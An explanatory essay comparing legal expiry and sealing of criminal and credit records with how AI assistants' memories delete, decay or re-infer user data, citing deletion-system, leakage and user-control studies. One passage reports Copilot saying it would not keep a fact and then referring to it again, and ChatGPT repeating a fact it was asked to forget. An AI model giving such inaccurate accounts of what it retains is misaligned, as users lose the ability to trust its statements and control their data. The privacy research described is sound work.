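The clearest evidence comes from "ban the box" laws, which delay when employers can ask about convictions. For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018), Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after these laws took effect. They randomly gave each applicant a name common among either Black or white men, and randomly gave some a felony conviction.

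When employers asked about convictions, applicants without one got 63% more replies than those with one. At employers that had to stop asking, white applicants went from getting 7% more replies than similar Black applicants to getting 43% more.

Agan and Starr concluded that employers were relying on an exaggerated idea of how many Black applicants have convictions. A rough calculation supports them. Suppose employers reply to 13% of applicants who have no conviction and 8% of those who have one, which gives the 63% difference. An employer who cannot ask, and who believes that a share s of a group has convictions, would reply to

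(13 − 5s)%

of that group. For guesses of this kind to widen the gap from 7% to 43%, employers would have to believe that about 65% of the Black applicants had a felony conviction, even if they assumed that none of the white applicants did. Chien cites an estimate of about a third for Black men overall, and it is presumably lower for men as young as these applicants.

Agan and Starr assigned the names and convictions at random, so their experiment is strong evidence about replies to applications, but it does not show who got the jobs. Jennifer Doleac and Benjamin Hansen tried to measure that in *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"* (2020). They used a monthly government survey from 2004 to 2014 to compare places that had adopted a ban-the-box law with places that had not. The 5.1% fall in employment among young Black men without a college degree, given in the previous section, is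 equal to 3.4 percentage points.

Later work has cast doubt on the size of that effect. Anne Burton and David Wasser corrected errors in the list of which places had a law and when. They still got a similar result with the same monthly survey, but found no significant effect with a much larger government survey, so the original effect may well be partly chance. It is also surprising that laws mostly covering only government jobs would reduce overall employment so much.

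Researchers disagree about whether ban-the-box laws help people with records. Terry-Ann Craigie (2020) found that people with records became about 30% more likely to hold a government job under these laws, and she found no sign of discrimination against young minority men. Evan Rose (2021) studied Seattle's law, which also covered private employers, and found almost no effect on the jobs or earnings of people with records. Seattle employers could still run a check later in the hiring process, so many may have rejected the same people then.

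Guessing at the application stage is therefore well established, but its effect on employment as a whole is not.

An assistant that has deleted a fact about a user could also guess it from what remains, such as a postcode or a request for cheap recipes. If it guessed that everyone from a poor district was short of money, deleting a note about one man's finances would protect him less and might affect his neighbours more.

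### Which remedies have worked

No one has tested these remedies in a trial, so the evidence for them is mostly indirect. It is strongest for making companies update their copies. Pennsylvania's courts require bulk buyers of records to collect a file of changes every week and delete whatever the courts have expunged. A company that ignores the file can lose access to the data, which threatens its business more than an occasional fine. Connecticut requires buyers to refresh their data, normally every month, and to delete erased records permanently. In Chien's sample, both states had low rates of restricted records on background checks, but New York's rate was about as low, and she did not measure the effect of the updating rules separately.

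These rules work only for records the state has already sealed. A company that updates its files every week will still copy the charges Pennsylvania's courts have overlooked. Chien considers making companies apply the sealing law themselves, even when the state has not. Companies already do something similar when they drop arrests after seven years. However, federal credit reporting law may prevent states from requiring them to apply sealing laws.

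An AI company has an advantage here because it holds both the chat and the memories made from it. It can learn that a user has deleted the chat without waiting for a weekly file from a court.

Audits have been good at finding failures. The public knows about the 200,000 Pennsylvania charges only because of work by Greiner and colleagues. Slightly over half of the charges that Chien rechecked were gone by 2024, though it is unclear whether the audit contributed to that. Most official audits would miss such failures. Pennsylvania's law requires a yearly audit of the plans and procedures for sealing, but not of whether eligible records have disappeared. California and Colorado require officials to report how many records they have cleared, but even a large total doesn't show how many the state has missed.

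Lawsuits over expired records have had mixed results. Several federal courts have held that a background check is inaccurate if it includes an expunged conviction, which gives the person grounds to sue the company. But in 1989 a federal court in New York found that a credit bureau had acted reasonably when it reported a judgment that a court had cancelled, because that court's docket still showed it. A lawsuit against the company may therefore fail when the state caused the error, and suing the state is usually harder. The Utah Legislature's *General provisions for automatic expungement and deletion* rules out damages if the state fails to identify or clear an eligible case. Chien adds that companies tend to treat the suits they lose as a cost of doing business.

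Lawsuits also depend on people knowing something has gone wrong. In a survey of 800 people with records in Pennsylvania, Utah and Michigan, more than half in each state had never heard of the sealing law. A government agency brought the NCO case, and the settlement required the firm to change how it worked, so borrowers did not have to notice a wrong date and sue.

None of these remedies stops an employer from guessing who has a record. Discrimination law already forbids rejecting someone because of race, but an applicant who never gets a reply has little chance of finding out why. Agan and Starr could detect the discrimination only by sending thousands of matched applications, which no single applicant can do.

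## Can an AI assistant forget what it has inferred?

Today's assistants can delete a message when a user asks, but what they inferred from it often remains. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, showed this with Google's Gemini. A user said "I live in Paris", then asked whether there was a river nearby, whether people could swim in it and which museums to visit. The user deleted the messages that mentioned Paris, but Gemini's answers about the Seine and the Louvre stayed in the chat. When the user then asked for help with a job application that required a preferred city, Gemini named Paris. Ohrimenko ran the test outside France, so Gemini can't have taken the city from the user's real location.

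ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot failed in a simpler way. A user told ChatGPT a fact and asked it to forget it, but the fact came up again in the next exchange. With Copilot, the user also removed the fact from the list of saved memories. Copilot replied that it would not keep the information, then referred to it again because the original chat still existed. Ohrimenko gives one example for each assistant, all from August 2026, so they show that this can happen but not how often. OpenAI warns users that they may also have to delete the chat, but someone whose assistant has agreed in conversation to forget something has little reason to look for that warning.

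### Which replies depend on a message

A model writes each reply from its context, so a reply may carry information from any message that was in the context at the time. Ohrimenko therefore defines the dependence set of a message as the message itself, every reply that had it in context, every reply that had one of those replies in context, and so on:

Dep(m) = {m} ∪ Dep(m′) for every reply m′ that had m in its context

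Suppose a user and a model take turns writing eight messages, and the user starts with "I live in Paris". The model has message 1 in context when it writes replies 2, 4 and 8, but it writes reply 6 from message 5 alone. The dependence set of message 1 is therefore {1, 2, 4, 8}, and a system has deleted message 1 only when all four are gone. Reply 6 and the user's other messages can stay. The definition is strict because it also requires deleting replies that had message 1 in context but didn't use it.

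An assistant with a short memory can retain a fact after losing the message that stated it, because its own replies may reveal the fact. Suppose the model receives only the last five messages, and the user says "I live in Paris" in message 1. The model has message 1 in context when it writes reply 4, and reply 4 reveals the city. When it writes reply 8, it receives only messages 3 to 7, but these include reply 4, so reply 8 can reveal the city too. The fact can persist in this way for as long as some reply in each five-message window repeats it.

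In an ordinary chat design, the model always receives the previous exchange, so each reply depends on the one before it, and deleting one message means deleting every reply that followed. Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, avoids this by storing every message in a database and, for each new question, giving the model only a few earlier messages, at most five, that are close to it in meaning. It then records which messages went into the reply. When the user asks to delete something, DeLLM finds the matching messages, uses its records to find every reply that depends on them, and deletes both the messages and the replies. It does not store the deletion request, because the request would repeat the fact the user wants deleted.

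Ohrimenko tested DeLLM with two small OpenAI models. In one test, 100 invented people each stated ten facts about themselves and then asked the system to remove one. In the other, the user supplied facts about fictional authors and asked the system to remove 40 of them. These are the percentages of questions about the removed facts that the systems could still answer:

| Model and test | No memory at all | Ordinary memory, after the request | DeLLM, after the request |
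|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano, personal facts | 1 | 96 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5 nano, personal facts | 1.7 | 98.5 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, authors | 32.5 | 70 | 27.5 |
| GPT-5 nano, authors | 35 | 95 | 37.5 |

DeLLM did about as well as a model that had never received the facts. Models without memory could guess about a third of the answers about authors, so the figures in the last two rows do not mean that DeLLM kept a third of the facts. GPT-5 nano with ordinary memory scored 89% on the author questions before the deletion requests and higher after them, perhaps because the requests had just mentioned the facts again.

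The ordinary system was easy to beat because it kept the whole conversation in context and had only an instruction to remove what the user asked. A fairer comparison is with a system that deletes every message close in meaning to the request. In a test on 20 of the invented people, one setting of this system cut correct answers about the removed facts to 9%, but it also cut correct answers about everything else from 100% to 86%. To match DeLLM's deletion rate, it had to remove so much that it could answer only about 26% of the other questions.

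On 100 existing conversations between people, DeLLM was modestly less accurate than a model that received the whole conversation. With GPT-4.1 nano, it answered 79% of questions correctly, compared with 84% for the full-conversation model. With GPT-5 nano, the figures were 69% and 76%. On the longer author texts, DeLLM did better than a model with full memory, probably because it had less irrelevant material to search through. Deleting some facts did not make it worse at answering questions about the rest.

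DeLLM records how replies depend on messages, but not how a user's own messages relate to each other, so a deleted fact can still be inferred from another message. If someone deletes "I live in Paris" after also writing "I usually run next to river Seine", DeLLM has no record of a link between the two. The man who asked about payday loans and late rent left only indirect clues, like the message about the Seine.

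Ohrimenko's definition also allows a system to keep a message on disk and mark it as unavailable, as long as the model never receives it again. This is the equivalent of sealing a criminal record. It would fix the man's holiday suggestions, but it wouldn't protect him if somebody stole the database.

### Copies outside the chat

Protecting someone against theft is harder, because software makes copies that no user can see. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, give the example of Alice, who tells her assistant that her new door code is 74200. That evening the assistant writes a summary of the day and a separate note of the code. A week later it writes a profile entry from the summary. If Alice deletes her message, the code can survive in all three, and in other places too:

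| Where a copy survives | Why |
|---|---|
| Summaries and profile entries | The model wrote them as separate items |
| Search index | It stores each memory as a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Software may only flag a deleted list, and someone who has the list can recover much of the text |
| Database files | A deleted row stays on the disk until something overwrites it |
| Backups | They preserve the system as it was before the deletion |
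| Safety logs | The company keeps them under separate rules, sometimes for years |
| Training copies | The company may have already taken a copy of the chat for its next model |

Mem0 is an open-source program that gives assistants a memory. Ameur and colleagues read the code of one version and found that deleting a memory saved its old text in a history table.

They then tested how much a thief could recover after deletion. A model wrote memories from ten long conversations with 71 planted secrets, and the researchers deleted the messages containing the secrets. A thief with all the files and the current encryption keys could still recover 70 of them. Giving each item its own key and destroying the deleted message's key only reduced this to 67, because the model had copied the secrets into other memories.

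Their own system, Linera, makes each memory's key depend on the keys of everything the model had in context when it wrote that memory. Destroying the key to Alice's message then makes the summary, the note and the profile entry unreadable at once, even in last night's backup, without anyone having to find the copies first. With Linera, the thief recovered none of the secrets.

The price is that a great deal of harmless memory becomes unreadable too. If a user deletes a random share p of messages, a memory written from f messages survives with a probability of about

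(1 − p)^f

When 1% of messages are deleted, a memory written from four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, compared with 27% for one written from 130. In the experiment, deleting 1% of messages destroyed 73% of memories when the model summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it took notes on four messages at a time. The short notes also produced better answers. The system can rewrite lost memories from the remaining messages, but it has to run the model again. A company that wants its assistant to forget cleanly therefore has good reason to avoid the single running profile that ChatGPT and Gemini now use.

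Linera cannot delete anything that left the system before the user asked for deletion, which would include safety logs and training copies held elsewhere. It also cannot help if Alice mentioned the code in another message and forgot to delete that one.

A leftover copy matters to most users only if it affects an answer. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave a model a secret code, had the system write a summary, deleted the original message and then asked for the code. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, produced the code in about two-thirds of cases, but never in an otherwise identical set-up that had not received it. The summary repeated the original messages word for word, so the result mostly confirms that a model will use what is in its context. When the researchers also rebuilt every summary that had drawn on the deleted message, the model never produced the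 code.

That remedy needs a complete record of which messages fed which summary. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that systems that compress memories into summaries have often already lost this record. The paper describes how deletion has to cascade through logs, summaries, search indexes and stored prompts, and it reports little research on the problem. Of the 435 works it surveyed, 269 dealt with retrieving stored items and 66 with forgetting them. Some newer designs make deletion harder because they keep a tamper-proof history of every change so that people can audit the assistant, and nothing can be deleted from that history.

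Removing a chat from a trained model is a different problem, because the model's weights mix together traces of all its training data. There is no separate item to delete and no record of what came from the chat. The reliable method is to retrain the model, or the affected part of it, without the chat, which is expensive. Cheaper methods estimate how the chat changed the weights and adjust them, but Ohrimenko notes that researchers have sometimes extracted the supposedly removed data afterwards.

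### Memories that fade

Everything so far starts with a user who asks for deletion. Decay methods need no request, which makes them closer to an expiry law. Most of them borrow from Hermann Ebbinghaus, a nineteenth-century psychologist who measured how quickly people forget. MemoryBank, an influential system from 2023, applied his forgetting curve to an assistant's memories. In its simplest form the curve is

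retention = e^(−λt)

where t is the time since the system last used or refreshed the memory, and λ sets how fast it fades. This is the half-life formula for down-weighting in another form. With λ at 0.1 per day, a memory has half its strength after about a week and 5% after a month. When the user brings the subject up again, the system resets t to zero and the memory starts again at or near full strength.

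In some designs, retrieval alone can trigger the reset, which creates a problem. Suppose the assistant looks up "short of money" whenever the man asks about buying something. Each look-up makes the note seem fresh, though he has said nothing new about his finances. A debt collector who re-ages an old debt also makes it seem recent, by reporting a false date.

MemoryBank also let every kind of fact fade at the same rate. Two systems from 2026 try to be more selective. Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *FSFM*, who work for China Mobile, combined the curve with a score for importance and tried it on records from the company's own marketing and service assistant. The score was

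0.4 × quality + 0.3 × business value + 0.2 × recency + 0.1 × safety

Whenever the store was more than 70% full, the system deleted the records with the lowest scores. It removed all the dangerous content that the researchers had planted, and searches ran about 30% faster. But it kept 54% of records with sensitive personal information in one province and 53% in a sample from all 31, partly because the formulaWeighted safety so lightly. A sensitive record lost only 0.2 points (a 2-point penalty multiplied by a weight of 0.1), while a detailed answer gained 1.2 for quality.

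The system's other results are hard to reconcile with its design. It lost nearly 30% of the records that Gu and colleagues had classed as important and kept almost all the generic ones. The researchers call this loss a trade-off, but the score was meant to prevent it. Whatever the cause, a system that forgets in order to save space and serve the business may not forget what its users want it to.

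Mullick and Tüzün (2026), in *Fortunate Recall*, gave different kinds of fact different half-lives:

| Kind of fact | Half-life |
|---|---|
| Identity, relationships | 19 days |
| Health, projects | 12 days |
| Hobbies | 8 days |
| Preferences and habits | 6 days |
| Money, obligations | 5 days |
| Practical arrangements | 4 days |

These are surprisingly short for facts such as a person's identity. But they are settings for ranking memories and do not estimate how long facts stay true, so a legislator could not take a retention period from this table. Mullick and Tüzün chose them by hand to keep the categories in balance. For ten of their eleven categories, using anything from a quarter to four times the chosen rate made little difference to which memories the system retrieved.

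Fortunate Recall also has rules that don't depend on gradual fading. A new fact replaces an old one about the same thing, so a rent of $1,100 replaces a rent of $950. A flight drops out once its date has passed. "Moved to London" replaces "lives in Istanbul", but "thinking about moving to London" does not.

The researchers tested the system with 516 questions about 40 invented people over 18 simulated months. Using the memories the system retrieved, a model answered 31% of the questions correctly and made up answers to 13%. With Mem0's memories, the figures were 19% and 32%. Much of the drop in made-up answers came from the model declining to answer more often. When the researchers removed the categories and kept only simple rules for replacement, expiry and retraction, the system retrieved suitable memories about as often, but made-up answers doubled.

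Mullick and Tüzün built both the system and the test, so they also tried a benchmark made by other researchers. Fortunate Recall answered 131 of the 280 questions correctly and Mem0 answered 92. But Fortunate Recall answered 135 with its forgetting rules switched off, so those rules can't explain its lead on that benchmark. Some of the rules had removed facts that were still current.

It also did badly at the task closest to a deletion request, in which a simulated user explicitly took back an earlier statement. It detected 19 of the 40 retractions and cleanly suppressed the old information in only 2. With this system's memories, the model still answered 37.5% of these questions correctly, more than with any rival system's, mainly because it often received both the old plan and the cancellation and identified which one applied.

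Even a decay system that worked perfectly would not satisfy someone who asked for deletion because, as Ding and colleagues explain, a down-weighted record is still there and the right question can still bring it up. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes one system that gradually lowers the resolution of old pages in a digital scrapbook, so that the details go first. That would be the wrong order for the man who was short of money. He wants the conclusion gone, and the details of his 2024 chats would show how old and temporary his problem was.

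### Drawing the same conclusion again

If the man deletes "short of money" and everything the assistant later wrote from it, his questions about payday loans and late rent remain. The dependence set doesn't include them because it contains only what the model derived from a message, and the questions came before the inference. The assistant can draw the same conclusion from them again.

Saleh and colleagues tested a simple version of this. They stored the three parts of a secret code in separate records, along with the rule for joining them, and made sure the complete code appeared nowhere. Three small models reconstructed the code in 62% to 99% of cases. This is easier than inferring that someone is poor, since the models had every part and the rule. Still, it shows that deleting every copy of an item is not enough if the parts needed to reconstruct it remain.

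One possible defence is to check new memories against a list of deleted ones. Saleh and colleagues built a filter that keeps a scrambled fingerprint of each deleted item and rejects any new entry that matches it exactly. But if it blocked "short of money", it would still let "on a tight budget" through, and a filter that recognised every paraphrase would need to keep some record of what the deleted words meant. Michigan's lifetime limits on sealing create a similar problem, because enforcing them requires a record of what has already been sealed.

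Conversations also keep supplying new evidence about users, and memory seems to increase the supply. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, used a language model to simulate 300 users, giving each one 24 characteristics, such as age, income and health insurance, from a real respondent to a US Census Bureau survey. Each user had 80 conversations with an assistant, making the same requests whether or not the assistant received summaries of earlier conversations. The system kept summaries in both cases. After every fifth conversation, a model read all the summaries and tried to infer the user's characteristics. The paper defines "leakage" as the share it got right, adjusted for overlap between characteristics.

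By the end, average leakage across four assistants was 59.3% with memory and 53.3% without. Conversations with memory were shorter, so at first they sometimes revealed less, but they later revealed more, and the gap generally widened. Even when an assistant never looked back at earlier conversations, a model could infer more than half of what the researchers tested from the record it left, although some of those answers will have been safe guesses.

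The extra 6 points came from a loop in which an assistant with memory mentions or assumes something it has stored, the user confirms it or lets it pass, and the next summary records it again. More than a third of replies from assistants with memory carried forward something from an earlier conversation. When Kaneko and colleagues edited out every mention of a characteristic for ten conversations, users revealed it less often. The drop was about twice the size expected if each mention affected only the user's next message.

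The same loop can preserve mistakes. About 3% of replies carried forward something false, and users corrected it only 31% of the time. The error appeared again in the next summary in 45% of cases, and the model repeated it at the next round of inference in a third. If the man ignores a remark about his tight budget and asks about trains, the assistant may save the remark with a new date, as though he had confirmed it.

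Refusing to discuss a subject did not reliably stop the model from making inferences about it. In one version, the simulated users tried to hide their characteristics, and those without health insurance declined to talk about insurance three times as often as those with it. After a refusal, the model became more likely to infer that the user had no insurance, whether or not that was true. The US ban on hinting that items have been omitted from a credit report prevents the same kind of guess.

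Simulated users may be more forthcoming than real ones, so the researchers also ran a trial in which eight people had 30 conversations each. They asked the participants not to state any of eight characteristics. The model correctly inferred between three and six of them for each person, and for all eight people, more of these first became clear while memory was on than while it was off. For seven of the eight, the model inferred at least one characteristic they did not remember mentioning. The group is too small to show how large memory's effect is.

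Kaneko and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mem0, which overwrites and deletes memories as facts change, and leakage was still 10 points higher with memory than without. They did not test what happens when a user deletes a particular inference, but this result suggests that the inference would often come back.

A short instruction worked better. It told the assistant not to state, presuppose or ask the user to confirm any of the listed characteristics unless the user raised them in the current conversation. The assistant could still use what people had asked for, tried or preferred. The researchers compared this with removing identifying details from users' messages or from the stored summaries. These are averages for two assistants, with quality on a scale of 1 to 5:

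| Setting | Leakage | Helpfulness | Consistency with earlier chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 53% | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Memory | 58% | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Memory, with details removed from messages | 49% | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Memory, with details removed from summaries | 51% | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Memory, with the instruction | 53% | 4.3 | 4.2 |

The instruction reduced leakage to the level without memory and kept most of the benefit. Removing details reduced leakage further but made the assistant much worse at continuing earlier conversations. The instruction still mostly kept leakage near the no-memory level when two stronger models read the summaries.

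In legal terms, the instruction is a ban on use. It would stop the assistant from assuming the man has a low income when he asks about a holiday, and so from prompting him to confirm it. But it deletes nothing, so a model that read the stored summaries could still infer about half of the characteristics.

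## Who should decide when to forget?

Kaneko and colleagues wrote the list of characteristics that their instruction told the assistant to leave alone. In a commercial assistant, somebody has to decide whether "short of money" belongs on such a list, or whether the note should disappear after a year. Companies and their models now make most of these decisions. Users can overrule them but seldom seem to, and in 2025 a court overrode the choice of users who had deleted their chats. Experience with criminal records suggests that people should be able to get an item removed early, but that its removal should not depend on their asking.

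### Leaving it to the person

The man in the example knows that he has had a good job for over a year, and he knows whether the old note bothers him. A woman who has just cleared her debts might want her assistant to remember them so that it can warn her about the next loan. A law that removed both notes on the same day would not account for this difference.

Petition-based relief leaves the choice to the person, but few people use it. Besides the 6.5% uptake in Michigan, Chien estimated in *America's Paper Prisons* (2020) that under 10% of eligible Americans had received relief. Law360's *Clean Slate* reported that only 825 of the more than 600,000 people who qualified had used an earlier New York law that let them apply for sealing. Chien blamed low awareness, poor data, and costly, complex procedures, and proposed that the state do the work instead of individuals.

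Between 2021 and 2023, Sarah Lageson, Ericka Adams and Elsa Chen interviewed 105 people in California, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Utah about the work of petitioning to clear a record. All of them had records that qualified for automatic relief. The Clean Slate Initiative funded the study. To petition, a person has to work out which charges qualify, collect papers from every court and police force involved, pay the fees and wait, sometimes for years. One woman in Utah had nine cases and took time off work to drive to a court an hour away. A man in Pennsylvania decided that his comfort was probably not worth the $500 a lawyer quoted him. Utah twice refused a woman because she had three misdemeanours, for retail theft, unlicensed dogs and fishing without a licence.

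Most of those interviewed liked the idea of automatic relief, but it left them no way to follow the process. Someone who petitions a court eventually gets an answer, but none of the four states told people when it had automatically sealed their records. A man in New Jersey kept searching for his own name in the state's database until his record stopped appearing. Another put off looking for a better job because he could not tell whether his record had been sealed. A few even saw the difficulty of petitioning as proof that they had earned forgiveness. The researchers recruited through advertisements, online panels and referrals, so the interviews show what kinds of burden exist but not how common each is.

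The survey of 800 people with records in Pennsylvania, Utah and Michigan gives a better idea of how many would never apply. According to the Clean Slate Initiative's *Research Brief*, 43% thought they might qualify for automatic sealing after reading a short description of their state's law, but only 24% of that group had heard of the law before. Awareness ranged from none of those without a high school diploma to 34% of those with a postgraduate degree. Just over one in four of those who had heard of the law had tried to find out whether they qualified. If the same was true of those who thought they might qualify, about 6% of that group had both heard of the law and checked. A state can seal the records of the other 94% automatically, even if they never file a petition.

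Automatic relief could still come with a notice. In *Seeking State Recognition in Automated Policymaking*, Wahmhoff and Lageson surveyed 750 eligible people in five states, and 94% said the state should tell people when it expunges their records. Most wanted a mailed letter, which they could keep as proof.

Telling people that their records have changed may not help them find work. The Clean Slate Initiative describes an experiment with people whose felonies California had reduced to misdemeanours without their asking. The Public Defender's Office told some of them by phone, email or letter, but the notice had no effect on employment. The brief suggests that a government agency may have been the wrong messenger, but Wahmhoff and Lageson's respondents preferred to hear from the state rather than from legal aid or community groups. A simpler explanation is that these people's convictions were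 still visible, though less serious. People still have a good claim to know what the state has done with their records, even if knowing doesn't help them get a job.

### What users do with memory controls

Deleting a saved memory is free and takes a few clicks, so the fact that few people petition courts to clear their records does not prove that users would neglect their assistants' settings. But users still have to know that the memory exists and think of removing it.

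Users ask for very little of what an assistant stores. Only 25 of the people whose data Dash and colleagues studied had made any detectable request to change ChatGPT's memory. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 memory updates and found that users had requested 4.64% of them, almost the same share as in the earlier study. OpenAI's help page told users at the time, "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers". These figures do not show that people object to the other 95%, and many may be glad not to have to dictate notes about themselves.

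There seems to be no large study of how many users review or delete memories, but several small ones suggest that only a minority do. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) gave participants a chatbot with a panel of privacy controls. Only two switched memory off, and neither was sure what that would do. Others left it on because they expected the chatbot to work worse without it. One participant at first wanted to keep chats out of training, but decided to share them after reading a description in line with ChatGPT's.

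People may like having controls they do not use. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), deletion and anonymity made people more willing to use a chatbot for emotional support than any other control, including a switch for memory. But among participants asked about opting out of training, only 14% had ever done so in an emotional conversation, and among those asked about processing chats only on their own device, only 4% had.

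Interviews help to explain this. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), Zhang, Ma and colleagues spoke to 18 users in China, mainly about ChatGPT. Some believed memory lasted only for a single chat, which could lead them to reveal more than they meant to. Others thought their chats went straight into training the model. One had switched memory on but never opened the page for managing it. Another could delete a memory on screen but doubted the company would delete it from its database.

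These users did want more control. They asked to view, edit and delete memories, and one asked for a "timed deletion function", which would amount to a personal expiry rule. They also knew that an assistant could infer things they had not told it, such as their job or where they lived, but they could only limit this by saying less. They wanted to see each inference with its confidence level and be able to delete it. Most participants were students in their twenties, and the group probably understood AI memory better than the general public does.

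Zhang and colleagues suggest that an assistant should treat an inference as a hypothesis and store it only after the user confirms it. If it had asked the man in 2024 whether he was short of money, he could have said no, or that it was only for a few months. In *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), one user of an AI companion asked it to check with him before using a memory, while another preferred to mark memories as outdated. But users would have to answer a lot of questions. The people Dash and colleagues studied had an average of about 32 memory entries each, and people who have to approve everything soon stop reading what they approve.

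Dash and colleagues built Attribution Shield, a tool that works even earlier, before the user sends a message. It predicts what an assistant might store from the message and suggests a more impersonal wording. Over 94% of the reworded messages no longer tied the sensitive information to the user. This does deal with inferences, but the user has to make a decision while trying to get help with something else.

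A standing instruction requires fewer decisions from users. In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) collected 179 incidents from 146 Americans who had told an AI something and later wanted it forgotten. Existing controls often failed them because users have to choose a temporary chat before the conversation begins, and people tended to realise afterwards that they had said too much. The researchers sorted the incidents into 15 categories, including some that privacy laws do not single out, such as moments of emotional vulnerability. They then built FENCE, a system in which a user picks categories once. The assistant can use the information in the current chat, but FENCE keeps any conversation in those categories out of memory unless the user makes an exception.

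Fifteen people tried both FENCE and the usual method of deleting memories afterwards. They found FENCE easier to use, trusted it more, and said they better understood what the system would remember. The test was small and used set tasks, so it cannot show whether people would keep their choices up to date for years. The researchers also limited their survey to people who had wanted an AI to forget something. Still, if one of the categories covered money troubles, the man could have avoided the problem by ticking a single box in 2024. But he would have had to foresee it, and most people leave default settings alone, so whoever sets the default decides for most users.

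### Leaving it to the company

The company usually decides how long an AI assistant remembers a user. The GDPR lets it keep personal data for "no longer than is necessary" for its purpose, but the company chooses that purpose, which gives it a lot of influence over the period too. If the purpose is to answer a user's question about payday loans, the chat is unnecessary once the user has the answer. If the purpose is to personalise all the user's future answers, the company can argue that it needs the chat for as long as the account exists. It has to tell the user the period or, if it can't, the criteria for setting one.

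The California Consumer Privacy Act similarly requires a business to say, when it collects information, how long it intends to keep each category or how it will decide. The business may not keep the information longer than is reasonably necessary for the purpose it disclosed. Neither law sets a number of years for chats or memories.

California law is unusually explicit that personal information includes inferences a business draws to build a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, behaviour or attitudes. This would cover an inference such as "short of money" in a memory summary. In March 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that people are entitled to see such inferences, even if the business made them itself.

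The Act's right to deletion may not cover inferences, because it applies to information that a business has collected "from" the consumer, and a company could argue that it produced the inference itself. The right to correction covers any inaccurate information that the business holds about a person, so a Californian in the man's position might do better to say that the note is wrong than to ask for its deletion. The GDPR's right to erasure applies to all personal data about someone, including inferences, but he would still need a legal ground, such as that the company no longer needs the note. The main assistants let users delete memories anyway, so the legal difference matters most for inferences that users cannot see.

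Two newer rules limit companies' freedom to decide how long to keep data about particular groups. The amended US children's privacy rule, which companies had to follow from April 2026, bans them from keeping the personal information of children under 13 indefinitely. Companies must publish a written policy stating why they collect the information, the business reason for keeping it and a deadline for deleting it, but they still choose the deadline. The rule applies only to services that are aimed at children or whose operators know that a user is a child.

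California's Delete Act applies to data brokers, which sell information about people they have no direct relationship with. Since January 2026, Californians have been able to send one deletion request to every registered broker through a state website. Since August, brokers have had to check for new requests at least every 45 days, and under the regulations, the data they must delete includes inferences. They must also keep deleting any new information they acquire about the person. This requirement is the most relevant to AI memory, because one request still works if the broker gets the same facts again. An assistant that talks to its users directly is not a data broker, so the man cannot use the Act to stop his assistant from repeating its inference.

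Regulators can enforce a general standard. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle the US government's allegations about its voice assistant, Alexa. The government said that Amazon kept children's voice recordings indefinitely by default, and sometimes kept the written transcripts after parents deleted the recordings. A transcript is derived from a recording, much as an AI assistant's memory is derived from a chat and can outlast it. But the penalty came after Amazon had kept the data for years, and parents could not have found the transcripts by checking their settings.

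There are good reasons to give companies some choice. They know what they store, how it affects answers and what it would cost to remove, and Google was able to set an 18-month default for Gemini without waiting for a law. But a company gains from keeping data that its users would be better off without, as in Bonatti and Cisternas's model of consumer scores. *Position* (2025) calls companies' opt-out systems "deliberately complex". Its examples show controls spread over several menus and many exceptions, but they don't show that anyone designed the systems to put users off.

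### A fixed rule or a general standard

Lawyers distinguish between rules, which settle the answer in advance, and standards, which leave someone to decide each case. The seven-year limit on reporting bad debts is a rule, while a requirement to keep data "no longer than is necessary" is a standard.

The legal economist Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that the choice depends largely on how often the question comes up. A rule costs more to write because legislators have to research the answer beforehand, but it is cheaper to apply. Leaving aside mistakes, a rule is the cheaper choice if

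n(s − r) > F

where n is the number of cases, s is the cost of deciding one under a standard, r is the cost of deciding one under a rule, and F is the extra cost of writing the rule. Suppose that a dispute under a standard takes $200 of officials' and lawyers' time, that applying a rule takes $5, and that writing the rule costs $10 million. The rule is then cheaper after about 51,000 cases.

Rules also make mistakes that a careful judge would avoid. If these cost an average of m more per case, the condition becomes

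n(s − r − m) > F

The rule pays for itself after about 105,000 cases if m is $100, but never does if m is $200. AI assistants have over a billion users, each with many stored items, so the cost of writing a rule hardly matters compared with the cost of mistakes. Forgetting a user's peanut allergy costs much more than forgetting that a user was short of money.

A rule also lets people work out, without a lawyer, when their records will expire. Under a standard, they may have to wait for a court to decide someone else's case. The GDPR began to apply in May 2018, but the EU's highest court did not decide until December 2023 that three years was too long for SCHUFA to keep a discharged bankrupt's record.

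Rules about forgetting often affect people who are neither the subject of the record nor its holder. When Chile deleted records of defaults, poorer borrowers with clean records were worse off. People with defaults and credit bureaus had little reason to consider those borrowers, whereas a legislature can hear from both groups of borrowers and voters can remove it. This is a strong argument for letting legislatures decide about credit and criminal records. It is weaker for a private assistant's memory, because few outsiders lose anything if the assistant forgets. A better argument for legislating on assistants is that users cannot bargain with the company over its default settings.

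Legislators do not always use this advantage well. Congress took its seven-year limit from a trade association and has left the dollar thresholds for the exceptions unchanged since 1996. Sealing laws, by contrast, are too detailed. *Understanding the Intent and Impact* (Hustedt, Bechtel and Lattimore, 2025) describes petitions as "typically burdensome and often costly", but also finds faults in the automatic laws meant to replace them. According to the Clean Slate Initiative's summary, it recommends starting the waiting period when a court decides the case, instead of when the sentence ends, and choosing conditions that officials can check against data they already have. A legislature that wants a computer to apply its rule has to give up some distinctions that a judge could make.

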